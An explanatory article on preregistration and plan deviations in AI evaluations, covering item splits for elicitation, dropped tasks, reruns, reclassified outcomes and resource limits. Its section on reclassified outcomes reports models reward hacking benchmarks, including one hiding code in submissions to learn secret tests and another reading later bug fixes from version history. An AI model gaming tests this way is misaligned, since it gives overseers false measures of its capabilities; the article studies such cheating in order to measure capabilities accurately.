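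### PREP-Eval's six phases

Carro and colleagues modelled PREP-Eval on CRISP-DM, a widely used procedure for data-mining projects from the late 1990s. It is aimed mainly at small and medium-sized teams without an established way of running evaluations. Its six phases are:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The team writes down why it is evaluating, what it will measure, and which resources and risks it faces. In one of the worked examples, a comparison of two face recognition systems, the goal is to learn whether the new system is better, worse or no different. The technical objectives then name the metrics, the groups of people and the lighting conditions.
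2. **Evaluation design.** The team surveys existing methods, chooses one and specifies the analysis. It has to justify the choice by something better than a benchmark's popularity.
3. **Project plan.** The team drafts a plan with a timeline and expected outputs, collects comments, and preregisters it in step 3.2.
4. **Data collection.** The team sets up the experiment, runs pilots if needed, collects the full data and cleans them.
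5. **Data analysis.** The team explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions and review.** The team draws conclusions, notes what went wrong, decides on next steps and completes the registration in step 6.4.

In step 3.2, the team submits the documents from the first three phases to a repository or version-control system that records the time. The team may leave out sensitive or irrelevant details, such as names and exact dates. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, includes a similar step between building a test and running it. In step 6.4, the team writes a final report in the same order as the plan, attaches the prompts and scoring guides, explains every deviation, and stores the report with the original plan. Carro and colleagues call steps 3.2 and 6.4 the desirable minimum. A team that works in short cycles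 can keep successive versions of the plan between these two steps.

Pilots belong to phase 4, after registration, so a team that learns something from a pilot has to depart from its plan almost at once. Carro and colleagues suggest a quick pass through the first three phases, then registration, feedback and revision, and only then a full pass. Phase 5 also allows a team to revise the analysis after a first look at the data, provided it records the reason. Readers can then see the revision, but they should treat the revised analysis as exploratory, since the data suggested it.

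Registration can be public or private. A private plan may go to a review board or a trusted outside body, which suits tests whose details could help someone cause harm. Carro and colleagues prefer public registration because it guards against "post-registration", in which a team registers a study it has already finished. Outside readers may ask for changes to a public plan, and a team that already has its results cannot easily make them. An oversight body could provide the same protection for a private plan by requiring even a minor change, but a plan that only the evaluator holds has no such protection.

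Storing the plan is also not enough if nobody can compare it with the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on people who use AI, warns that preregistration without disclosure of the outcomes gives only weak protection against selective reporting. At the third of its four levels of transparency, an independent party confirms that the registration is complete and was made before data collection. For *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what language models leave out of clinical answers, the researchers registered their plan on OSF, a public registry, before the main data collection, and later published each registered test beside the one they ran.

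Carro and colleagues advise against using PREP-Eval for evaluations on very short timelines, for purely exploratory work, and for routine tests whose methods and decision rules are already standard. They consider it most useful when the results will serve as evidence in an audit, an external review or a high-stakes decision. The two recommendations conflict when an outside tester gets a new model a few days before release, because the test is both rushed and important. The protocol also does not specify who should receive and manage the registrations.

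### The International Network's guidance

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance that defines preregistration as agreeing on the approach and objectives before collecting data, and calls it best practice. Evaluators document, review, revise and approve the experiments, along with draft reports of the results, before they begin to set up the model for testing, so they do most of the work before they receive the model. A draft report with empty tables also helps them notice missing measurements while there is still time to add them. The definition doesn't require a public registry or an outside timestamp, so a team can satisfy it with internal approval alone, which helps the team plan but gives outsiders little to check.

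The guidance covers automated tests of language models and builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Tests of agents are outside its scope, although the Network says that many of the practices apply to them too. Its most detailed advice concerns elicitation. The Network wants evaluators to divide the items into three sets with nothing in common:

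- **Exploratory set.** Two to five items for trying things by hand and reading the answers.
- **Tuning set.** Usually 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set.** Usually 20–30% of the items, for the final reported run. Nobody looks at it during tuning.

Tuning on the same items used for the reported score inflates that score. Suppose a model would solve half of all possible items with any of ten prompts. On 100 items, each prompt's score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would average about 58%, but the chosen prompt would average 50% on fresh items. In practice, the prompts are tested on the same items, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller.

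Splitting the items removes the bias but makes the final score less precise. A test of 200 items might have 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for evaluation. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 7.1 points on 50 items, compared with 3.5 points on all 200. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more, so an evaluator with thousands of items can keep a much larger share for the final run.

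The Network also suggests using the exploratory set to check that results roughly match published scores, in case a provider is serving the model badly. Five items can reveal empty or garbled replies but are too few to detect a ten-point drop in score.

Evaluators must log every change they make during elicitation, with the reason and the effect on the results. They must also record the settings they discarded and why they chose the final ones, and label each log with its purpose, such as debugging, development or final test. A reader can then count the attempts behind a score and see how much the last change raised it. Readers can detect a biased procedure from these records only if the evaluator kept every run, which a plan can require from the start.

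### Adapting to a new model under a plan

In AI evaluation, the strongest objection to fixing the protocol before the run is that nobody can write the right prompt for a model nobody has used yet. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An evaluator who fixed one prompt months in advance could badly underestimate a new model, which in a test for dangerous capabilities is a worse mistake than overestimating it.

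A plan can instead fix the procedure for finding the prompt. For the 200-item test above, it might contain these rules:

1. Tune only on the 146 tuning items.
2. Change only the prompt, the reasoning effort and the tool descriptions. The scorer and the token budget stay the same.
3. Try at most 12 configurations per model, and keep the logs of all of them.
4. Choose the configuration with the highest mean score on the tuning items, or the cheaper one in a tie.
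5. Store a hash of the chosen configuration, then run it once on the 50 evaluation items.

Nobody knows the final prompt at registration, but an outsider can check the logs to see whether the evaluator followed each rule. The limit of 12 also makes comparisons between models fairer. Without it, a company could tune its own model forty times and a rival's model four times, then describe both as "elicited".

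*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes personalised content, used a plan of this kind. The researchers fixed the dataset, evaluator, scoring rules and stopping criteria, limited the number of changes to the system, and kept all failed attempts. After revealing the formal dataset, they could not tune a later version on it and present the new result as independent confirmation. The same problem affects any laboratory that tests one model after another. After the first final run, the staff have seen how a model answers the evaluation items, and that knowledge can influence the next round of tuning. They need new items, or a separate team for tuning, to keep it from affecting later scores.

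Vaccaro's template lets researchers adapt the protocol in stages, with a decision rule for each. For example, if a pilot gives accuracy below 20%, the researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens, and if accuracy exceeds 90%, they switch to harder items from a backup set. Without such a rule, a researcher could make the test easier or harder until the models differed in the expected direction.

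A new model may still need something the plan doesn't cover, such as a different format for calling tools. The evaluator can then amend the plan and date the amendment. This doesn't bias the final score as long as nobody has opened the evaluation set. Once someone has opened it, a change to the prompt is a deviation that affects the reported result.

A procedure cannot supply good ideas for prompts. The AI Security Institute's checklist covers baselines, pilots and the separation of training and test data, but the institute treats norms for the more intuitive parts of elicitation as still developing. A score from a planned search therefore shows what one team achieved with a stated amount of effort, and a more skilled team might get better results from the same model.

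### Time, exploration and backdated plans

Carro and colleagues concede that their preregistration protocol may take more time and resources than other approaches, because teams have to keep records throughout. They reply that most of the work has to happen anyway, and that a team is better off discovering before an expensive run that it has too few items for its analysis. They add that the UK AI Security Institute has reported using preregistration to speed up its evaluations. Their reply is convincing for a large agent test, where design mistakes waste the whole run, but weaker for a small test that a team could repeat.

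Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated people, argue that an experiment that takes thirty seconds and a dollar hardly needs a registered plan, because anyone can rerun it. Vaccaro answers that the low cost makes it easy to search through many configurations without reporting the search. Rerunning the published code will reproduce the published result even if the researcher found it on the thirtieth attempt. Reviewers could try other configurations, but they rarely have the time.

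Preregistration still allows discoveries, because it requires researchers only to label unplanned analyses as exploratory. In *Auditing the Audit*, the researchers discovered two of their failure modes after registration and classified every later analysis as exploratory. They could still publish the findings, but readers know that a new study should test them. A journal or a company's management may give exploratory results less weight, and lower confidence is appropriate in these cases.

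A harder objection to answer is that a dishonest evaluator can run the experiment first and register the plan afterwards. Vaccaro's template includes a declaration that data collection hasn't begun, which makes a lie riskier but doesn't prevent it. *Auditing the Audit* stored its plan in a version-control system and printed the hash of that version in the paper. The hash can show that the file hasn't changed since the paper appeared, but the author's own computer normally sets the version's date, so a date from an outside registry is harder to fake. Even a genuine date proves only that the plan existed by then, and the evaluator may already have run the test.

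To close this gap, Thomas and colleagues have the researcher register the whole procedure and a list of eligible kinds of model, then run the experiment on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested the idea on two tasks without a real effect. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, although the researchers presumed that people had written them all. In the other, models picked the lower-calorie day in each of 100 pairs of food diaries, and the later day was lower about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 configurations, they counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

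The false effect disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Of the seven configurations that had given a false effect on the previous model, six did not give one on Grok 4.20.

The diary result doesn't show that a new model stops false findings better than a fresh set of items would, because random guessing could often reach the threshold. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. A second random result would then fall short about 69% of the time, close to the 73% in the experiment. Waiting for a new model does ensure that nobody has run the experiment on it beforehand. The average wait was 14.5 days, and the median was 10.3.

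This method suits studies that use a language model as an instrument and can accept a different one, but it cannot help an evaluator who has to test one particular model. If that model is not yet public, the evaluator can register the plan before the developer grants access, and the developer's record of the date it granted access lets an outsider check whether the plan came first. If the model is already public, there is no such date, and readers depend on the evaluator's own account of earlier runs.

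## What changes between plan and execution

A deviation is any difference between the planned and the executed protocol. An evaluator may have to deviate because a task's environment doesn't start, the provider rejects requests, an agent finds the answer key, or the developer sends a new version of the model. Most deviations in agent tests have innocent causes, since these tests rely on far more software than multiple-choice tests do. Innocent deviations can still bias a score, so it helps to sort deviations by how they affect it.

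| Deviation | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Items not run | Tasks whose environment won't start | Up or down, within limits that a reader can calculate |
| Trials repeated | A second attempt after each failure | Up, if the decision to repeat depends on the outcome |
| Outcomes reclassified | A success gained by cheating becomes a failure | Up or down, depending on the counting rule |
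| Settings changed midway | Later trials get more memory | One average mixes two conditions |

### Items not run

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from resolved bug reports and requests in open-source Python projects. A model must change a project's code without seeing the tests used to grade the change. According to OpenAI, some tests check that the change fixes the problem, and others check that the rest of the software still works. Each task needs a working copy of an old version of a project, and some of these copies are hard to set up. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in its o3 and o4-mini evaluations because of infrastructure problems.

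Suppose, hypothetically, that a model solved 343 of the 477 tasks. Its score on the tasks it attempted is 343/477, or 71.9%. Nobody knows how it would have done on the other 23, but it could have solved no fewer than none and no more than all of them. With s tasks solved, m tasks missing and N tasks in the full test, the full score therefore lies between

s / N and (s + m) / N

Here, the model's score on the full test lies between 68.6% (343/500) and 73.2% (366/500). The width of this range is m/N, or 23/500 = 4.6 points, whatever the model's score. If a rival solved 355 of all 500 tasks, its score of 71.0% would fall inside the range, so the two published scores could not show which model was better on the full test. If both evaluators had published results for each task, a reader could compare the models on the 477 tasks they shared.

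The true error is usually much smaller than the range allows. It depends on how the missing tasks differ from the others:

score on tasks run − score on all tasks = (m / N) × (success rate on tasks run − success rate on missing tasks)

If the hypothetical model would have solved half of the 23 missing tasks, its full score would be 70.9%, one point below the reported figure. If the missing tasks were as hard for it as the rest, the two scores would be the same.

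Dropping items is harmless for a comparison if every model loses the same items and the reason is unrelated to the models' answers. For an absolute score, the missing items must also be few or similar in difficulty to the others. Epoch AI comes close to meeting these conditions in *SWE-bench Verified*. It leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its infrastructure, for instance because their tests need network access or the project conflicts with the listed software versions. It runs the remaining 484, one of them with an amended list of tests, and expects a negligible effect on the score.

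Other evaluators have dropped different numbers of tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, while later Anthropic releases used all 500 after the company fixed the problems. Each choice may be reasonable, but a small gap between two of these models could come from the difference in tasks. Sonnet 3.7's score on all 500 tasks could vary by up to 2.2 percentage points, depending on how many of the 11 missing tasks it would have solved.

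If a task is so broken that no correct answer can pass, leaving it out improves the measurement. A model that solves 70% of 484 working tasks would score 67.8% if the evaluator also counted 16 impossible tasks as failures. But the search for broken tasks can introduce bias. For its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reviewed many failed runs by an early checkpoint and identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding these tasks raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

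METR calls this a "highly biased procedure" because its staff examined only failures. A faulty task that the model passed would have stayed in the set, so the correction could hardly lower the estimate. METR kept the original figure as its main result and found that removing the same seven tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by about the same proportion, 28%, so the comparison between the two models barely changed.

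### Trials repeated

Stenstrom and colleagues never retry a well-formed wrong answer, because doing so inflates the score. The size of the effect depends on how good the model is. If a model solves each task with probability p and the evaluator reruns every failure once, the expected score is

p + (1 − p) × p = 1 − (1 − p)²

If each failed task is rerun once, a success rate of 60% becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, or 84%. A better model's 80% would rise only to 96%, so rerunning both models' failures would shrink the gap between them from 20 points to 12. If only the weaker model got reruns, its 84% would beat the other model's 80%.

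The formula assumes that every task is equally hard for the model, which gives the largest possible gain for a given average success rate. If the model always solves 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 40, rerunning the failures changes nothing. Real results lie between these two cases. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, one rerun of every failure would raise its score on this group from 50% to about 58%. The formula would predict 75%.

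Repeating a trial after a fault unrelated to the outcome adds no bias. Suppose a model with a 60% success rate attempts 100 trials, and a server outage stops ten at random. The model solves about 54 of the other 90, and repeating the ten should add about six successes, for a score of about 60%. Dropping the ten would give the same score on average, with slightly less data, while counting them as failures would give about 54%.

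The evaluator must look for the fault in successful trials too. Suppose the logs of ten trials show a short network interruption that affected no result, and six of these trials succeeded. If the evaluator checks only the failures and reruns the four that were interrupted, the expected score rises from 60% to 62.4%. Rerunning all ten would leave the expected score at 60%.

Some faults look like infrastructure problems but depend on what the model does. An agent that installs large software packages may run out of memory and crash its container, the isolated environment in which it works. Suppose an agent does this in half of its trials, always crashes, and solves 60% of the others. Its score is 30%. If the evaluator treats each crash as a technical fault and repeats the trial until the container doesn't crash, the score becomes 60%, because the reruns replace every trial in which the agent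 chose to install the large packages.

In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) decided in advance how to separate model failures from infrastructure failures. They tested whether language models can write correct input for particle physics software, giving 28 main tasks and three debugging tasks to 42 deployments, meaning models reached through particular endpoints. They repeated calls that ended in quota errors, server errors, timeouts, missing responses or crashes of their own software. They kept and scored all completed answers, including malformed ones.

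Under this policy, Singh and Vempati repeated four calls to the model Sarvam-105B because the provider had rejected the requests without returning any text. They used the same model name, prompts, settings and route, and they state that the new answers are later measurements, not recovered text from the original calls. The released data mark which records are repeats. Even if the rejections were related to the content of the requests, they could affect at most four of the model's 31 results. Timeouts are less certain, since a model that writes very long answers may time out more often.

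*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) used a looser rule. In this test of 1,300 items, models infer the logical rules of a small causal system from tables of data, and a program checks whether the proposed rules reproduce the data. For some items, Batzoglou called a model again with the same prompt and settings until the stored response was valid. The decision to retry did not depend on accuracy scores, so a valid but wrong answer was not retried. The final data do not include a uniform count of retries per item.

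Repeating invalid calls can still raise a score, because producing a valid answer is part of the task. A model that gives a valid answer on 80% of calls, and gets half of its valid answers right regardless of the item, scores 40% with one call per item. If the evaluator repeats every invalid call until the answer is valid, the model scores 50%, the same as one that never makes a formatting mistake. A count of retries would reveal the difference, because the first model would need 1.25 calls per item on average. Batzoglou warns that the published rates of valid answers are not one-call rates, but readers cannot convert them without the retry counts.

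Singh and Vempati's results therefore describe what a user gets from one completed call, while Batzoglou's describe the quality of the answers after an unknown amount of filtering for format. Such filtering may suit a study of causal reasoning, where formatting is a nuisance, but the filtered results are a poor basis for deciding whether to use a model in a program that calls it once.

Repeating a whole test and choosing among the results raises scores in a similar way. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks with three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run selected, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and normally distributed scores, the best of five runs would exceed the model's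 average by about 1.7 points. Scores varied more on the smaller physics test, where one local model passed between 13 and 16 of 28 tasks across five repeats, a difference of almost 11 points.

METR plans six runs for each task. According to METR, these roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but staff often have to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Restarts after an outage fit the neutral case above. Repairing a task changes the test, so results from before and after the repair do not belong in the same average.

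### Outcomes reclassified

An evaluator may finish every planned trial and then decide that some recorded successes should not count. This happens most often when an agent exploits the test, which evaluators call reward hacking. METR (2026) also calls it cheating, which it defines as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows.

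METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 because of a reclassification of this kind, with no change in the model's outputs. According to OpenAI, the successes that METR stopped crediting came from reward hacking.

Under METR's standard rule, a cheating attempt is a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the task as intended. Counting it as a success instead measures how often the agent satisfies the scorer by any means. Neither rule measures whether the model could have solved the task honestly without the exploit. The cheating attempts therefore resemble the 23 missing programming tasks, and the two rules give a low and a high estimate of the honest success rate.

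Evaluators can also drop the cheating attempts. METR tried all three treatments on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

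| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Dropping the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. It also assumes that the model would have done as well on those attempts as on its honest ones. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

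Reclassifying a few runs can change an estimate considerably. METR used an automatic monitor to search 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs for reward hacking. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14, about 4% of the total. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and lowered the upper end of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6. The effect is large because the estimate comes from a curve fitted to the results, and a few successes on long tasks can shift that curve a lot.

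METR also calculated an estimate that both counted the reward hacks as successes and removed the seven problematic tasks. The result was about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the main estimate, but METR argued that even this was far below the level that would concern it. Such a check is valuable because a conclusion that passes it doesn't depend on one disputed rule. For GPT-5.6 Sol the same check failed, and METR based its judgement of risk partly on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend.

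These corrections also depend on detecting the cheating. METR's monitor caught 95% of known examples from other models, but that rate may not hold for new kinds of exploit. METR also notes that harness prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators who apply the same counting rule to the same model may therefore reclassify very different numbers of trials.

Sometimes the test environment makes an exploit easy. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, beat much larger models on SWE-bench. The environment had apparently contained each project's full version history, including the later bug fixes, and the model read the solutions there. Reclassifying the successes would remove the false credit, but only a new run in a repaired environment could show how many of the tasks the model can solve on its own.

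Evaluators must make the same choice between counting rules when a model refuses tasks. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses to attempt 10. Counting the refusals as failures gives 60%, and dropping them gives 66.7%. If the model could have solved every task it refused, the result would be 70%. The 60% figure describes what a customer gets from the product, but it would be a poor estimate of what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

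That second question matters in tests for dangerous capabilities. In guidelines from 2024, METR classed ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, since a small amount of further training would probably remove them. It put bugs in the agent, task or infrastructure in the same category. Under the guidelines, an evaluator could fix the cause and rerun the trial, patch the failure and continue, or count the run as a success. METR offered these options to avoid underestimating a model. In a comparison between models, they would favour whichever had more failures judged spurious.

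METR also warned that researchers should not use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower a total score. A developer might want a low score on a dangerous task and a high score on a coding leaderboard, so whether an increase or a decrease is suspicious depends on the purpose of the test. METR described its categories as informed guesses and had not yet confirmed them experimentally.

Evaluators have other ways to handle refusals. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which the name suggests had fewer safeguards. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals, although refusals still made up a large part of the remaining errors. Removing the tasks for every model keeps the comparison equal, but the test then covers less of the work that models refuse to do. OpenAI recommends that reports state whether the results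 include refusals and how many samples the refusals compromised.

An evaluator may also have to reclassify outcomes because the scorer was wrong. Singh and Vempati found that two of their scorers required conventions that the prompts never mentioned, such as a particular name for the output folder. They corrected both scorers and rescored all 42 deployments, which raised the number of passes on one of the two tasks from none to four. Correcting the scores only for models that complained, or only for those with surprisingly low results, would have favoured those models.

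Another difference remained in the scoring. When a task asked for commands in the physics software's own syntax, the scorer rejected any answer wrapped in formatting marks, but the scorers for structured answers removed the marks first. On the 85 results that Singh and Vempati could check, removing the marks and any visible reasoning for both kinds of task raised the passes on the command tasks from 2 to 11. The structured tasks still had 72 passes, so the main finding held, but its size depended on the scoring rule. Singh and Vempati had not yet rescored all 42 deployments under a single rule.

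### Settings changed midway

Agent tests depend on the computer as well as the model, because the agent installs software, runs programs and checks its work there. Evaluators often change the computer's resource limits after seeing crashes in the first trials. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how such a change can affect a score. The company's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and infrastructure errors stopped as many as 6% of tasks.

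The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced the benchmark's recommendations for memory and processors. The software that runs a container has two settings, the resources it guarantees and the limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a trial. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerated such spikes.

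Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no upper limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows three of the settings.

| Upper limit on resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended value (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended value | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
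| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended value mainly prevented crashes, and the success rate hardly changed because most of the crashed trials would have failed anyway. Above that level, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, so at least 2 points came from trials that would not have crashed under the lower limit. Anthropic explains that agents with more resources could use approaches such as installing large packages or running memory-hungry tests.

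The memory limit can also favour one model over another. For a task that requires fitting a statistical model, some AI models first installed several large data-science packages, which exhausted the memory under tight limits before they had written any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. Both approaches can solve the task given enough memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which needs fewer resources. Anthropic varied the memory for 227 problems with ten samples each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models but varied in size, and Anthropic had not rigorously tested other companies' models. It recommends setting a guaranteed amount of resources and a separate upper limit for each task, and treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with scepticism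 until evaluators have documented and matched their settings. Anthropic also noticed, but did not formally measure, that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because of API traffic.

Time limits can have similar effects. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers followed Anthropic's approach of running the tasks with generous resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the final results. Every task now allows the agent eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and it used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A shorter limit would presumably have hurt Sonnet 5 more than Opus 5. A token budget that an evaluator sets deliberately can affect scores in the same way.

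When the protocol changes mid-evaluation, the order of the trials determines which model benefits. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, take Terminal-Bench with five trials per task. Containers keep crashing while A runs under strict limits, so the evaluator removes the limits before testing B. If the effect is as large as in Anthropic's experiment, B will appear 6 points better. If the evaluator instead alternates between the models in complete rounds of one trial per task, and removes the limits after each model has finished two rounds, both averages rise by about 3.6 points and the gap stays near zero.

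Alternating works only to the extent that the change helps both models equally, which is doubtful given Anthropic's results for different Claude models. It also doesn't fix the absolute scores, because each average combines two rounds run under strict limits with three run under none. It is safer to repeat the first two rounds under the new setting and keep the old results separately.

Changing the harness halfway could do more damage. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI found that switching the harness alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Repairing the evaluation framework also counts as a change of settings if the repair can affect the agent. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the organisation's first large runs on 731 programming tasks uncovered several faults in the framework,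 which it then fixed. A small pilot may not reveal such faults, so evaluators should expect to find some after registration.

Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show what evaluators must redo after a change. A change to the prompts, tools, data or resources of the agent's environment raises the first number, and evaluators have to rerun their trials. A change to the scorer raises the second, and they can regrade saved outputs. Changes to documentation and similar details raise the third, and old results remain valid. The same distinctions are useful within a single evaluation. An evaluator who corrects the scorer on the third day can regrade the first two days' outputs, but has to rerun those trials after doubling the environment's memory.

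The developer may also change the model during the test. In November 2025, METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 4th and a second checkpoint on the 7th. OpenAI declared the second one final on the 11th, then warned a day later that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR's report uses results collected after that warning, except where it clearly refers to the early checkpoint. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report for review only two days after the warning.

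## Recording deviations from the plan

A changed protocol can still produce a useful result if readers can see what changed. A simple way to show them is a list with one entry per deviation, stored with the plan and logs. The invented entry below continues the earlier example, in which an evaluator compares models A and B on 80 command-line tasks and stops each trial after three hours.

| Part of the entry | Content |
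|---|---|
| Planned | Each trial stops after 3 hours; reaching the limit is a failure |
| Done | 3 hours in rounds 1 and 2; 5 hours in rounds 3 to 5 |
| When | 14 May, after 320 of 800 trials |
| Why | 38 trials reached the limit while the agent was still installing software |
| Who knew the results | The engineer who raised the limit had read logs with pass and fail marks; nobody had computed scores for A or B |
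| Effect on the conclusion | B leads by 5 points in rounds 1 and 2 (95% interval −6 to 16) and by 11 points in rounds 3 to 5 (1 to 21); the claim that B is better holds only for the longer limit |

An outside reader needs the old and new values to judge a change, so an entry with only the words "time limit adjusted for stability" would be accurate but of little use. The number of trials finished before the change matters more than the date, because it shows which results came from which setting.

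People who have seen no outcomes cannot choose a change because of how it would affect the score. In the example, the engineer had seen some outcomes, so readers will want to know how many of the 38 timeouts came from each model. If 30 came from B, a longer time limit was likely to help B, whatever the engineer intended.

To show how a deviation affects the conclusion, the evaluator should report the result both as planned and as executed. If the planned result cannot be obtained, the evaluator may still be able to calculate bounds on it, for example when some tasks never ran. Otherwise, the evaluator should record in the entry that the effect is unknown and narrow the claim.

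Other fields judge deviations in a similar way. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software that compares plans with publications, cites the psychologist Daniël Lakens on the difference between trivial deviations and those that reduce the severity of a test, roughly its ability to expose a false claim. A longer time limit chosen before anyone sees results leaves the severity almost intact. If the evaluator chose it because B was behind, the test is much weaker, since the evaluator could have kept changing settings until B won. In clinical trials, the dividing line is unblinding, when the people who analyse the data learn which patients received the treatment. Before then, they can correct the analysis without favouring either group. AI evaluators can similarly replace the models' names with codes in the logs that engineers read during a run.

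### Four studies and their deviations

Four studies from 2026 reported deviations from their plans, and the severity of the consequences did not match the size of the deviations. The smallest deviation had the strictest consequence, in *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), which tested whether an AI agent solves more programming tasks if it writes a plan before starting work. The protocol for one part of the study required 1,200 valid outcomes and no unresolved errors, but there were only 1,199 valid outcomes. In the remaining trial, the agent asked for a search tool that was not allowed in the planning stage, and retries did not solve the problem.

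Zhang and colleagues recorded the requirement as "gate not met" and downgraded this whole part of the study to supporting evidence. It included 480 complete trials at a higher token limit, in which agents that planned with the task description in view scored 29.6 points higher than agents that started work directly.

They then calculated the affected comparisons twice, once counting the missing trial as a failure and once as a success. Letting the planner see the task description raised the success rate by 16.25 or 16.67 points, a clear gain either way. At the lower token limit, planning with the description lowered the success rate by 10.00 or 9.58 points compared with not planning, and the upper end of the 95% interval moved from 0.0 to +0.4. One trial in 240 can therefore decide whether a borderline interval extends past zero, and Zhang and colleagues treated this comparison as unresolved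 in both versions.

The protocol treated execution errors as missing outcomes, and Zhang and colleagues followed it for the missing trial, although this somewhat weakened their claims. The trial could reasonably have counted as a failure from the start, because an agent that insists on a forbidden tool has failed in much the same way as one that crashes its own container.

The deviation in *IatroBench*, a study of omissions in clinical answers, was far larger. David Gringras, the physician who ran the study, planned for Claude Opus 4.6 to score every main-run response under a detailed protocol. Only 245 of the 3,600 responses, about 7%, received such scores. Gringras combined them with 540 scores from a pilot, although the plan excluded pilot data from the analysis.

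The table of registered and executed tests shows, for example, that the plan specified bare prompts but the models received a system prompt, "You are a helpful AI assistant." Gringras does not estimate the effect of this change. The table lists the registered and executed tests as identical for five of the eight hypotheses, but this refers only to the statistical method. The switch to pilot scores affects all eight hypotheses but is listed in a separate row at the top, so a reader who looks up one hypothesis can miss it.

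The entry for the first hypothesis is more informative because it gives the results of both the registered analysis and the changed one. The hypothesis was that every model leaves out important information, measured as a median score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. When Gringras analysed individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty replies the worst score, all six models met the criterion. Under the registered analysis, which averages by scenario and excludes empty replies, five models met it and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). Gringras lists the hypothesis as supported, but the confirmed claim covers only five models.

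Gringras also skipped a planned check on the scoring. Physicians were to grade some responses, and Gringras would revise the scoring prompt if Cohen's kappa between their grades and Claude's scores fell below 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Two physicians did grade 100 responses, but Gringras used their grades to check another scorer, and only seven of the 100 also had scores from Claude. On those seven, Claude's mean omission score was 1.43, and the physicians' means were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven responses are very few, and the physicians used the other scorer's more lenient rubric, but the planned check could have shown whether such a gap was real.

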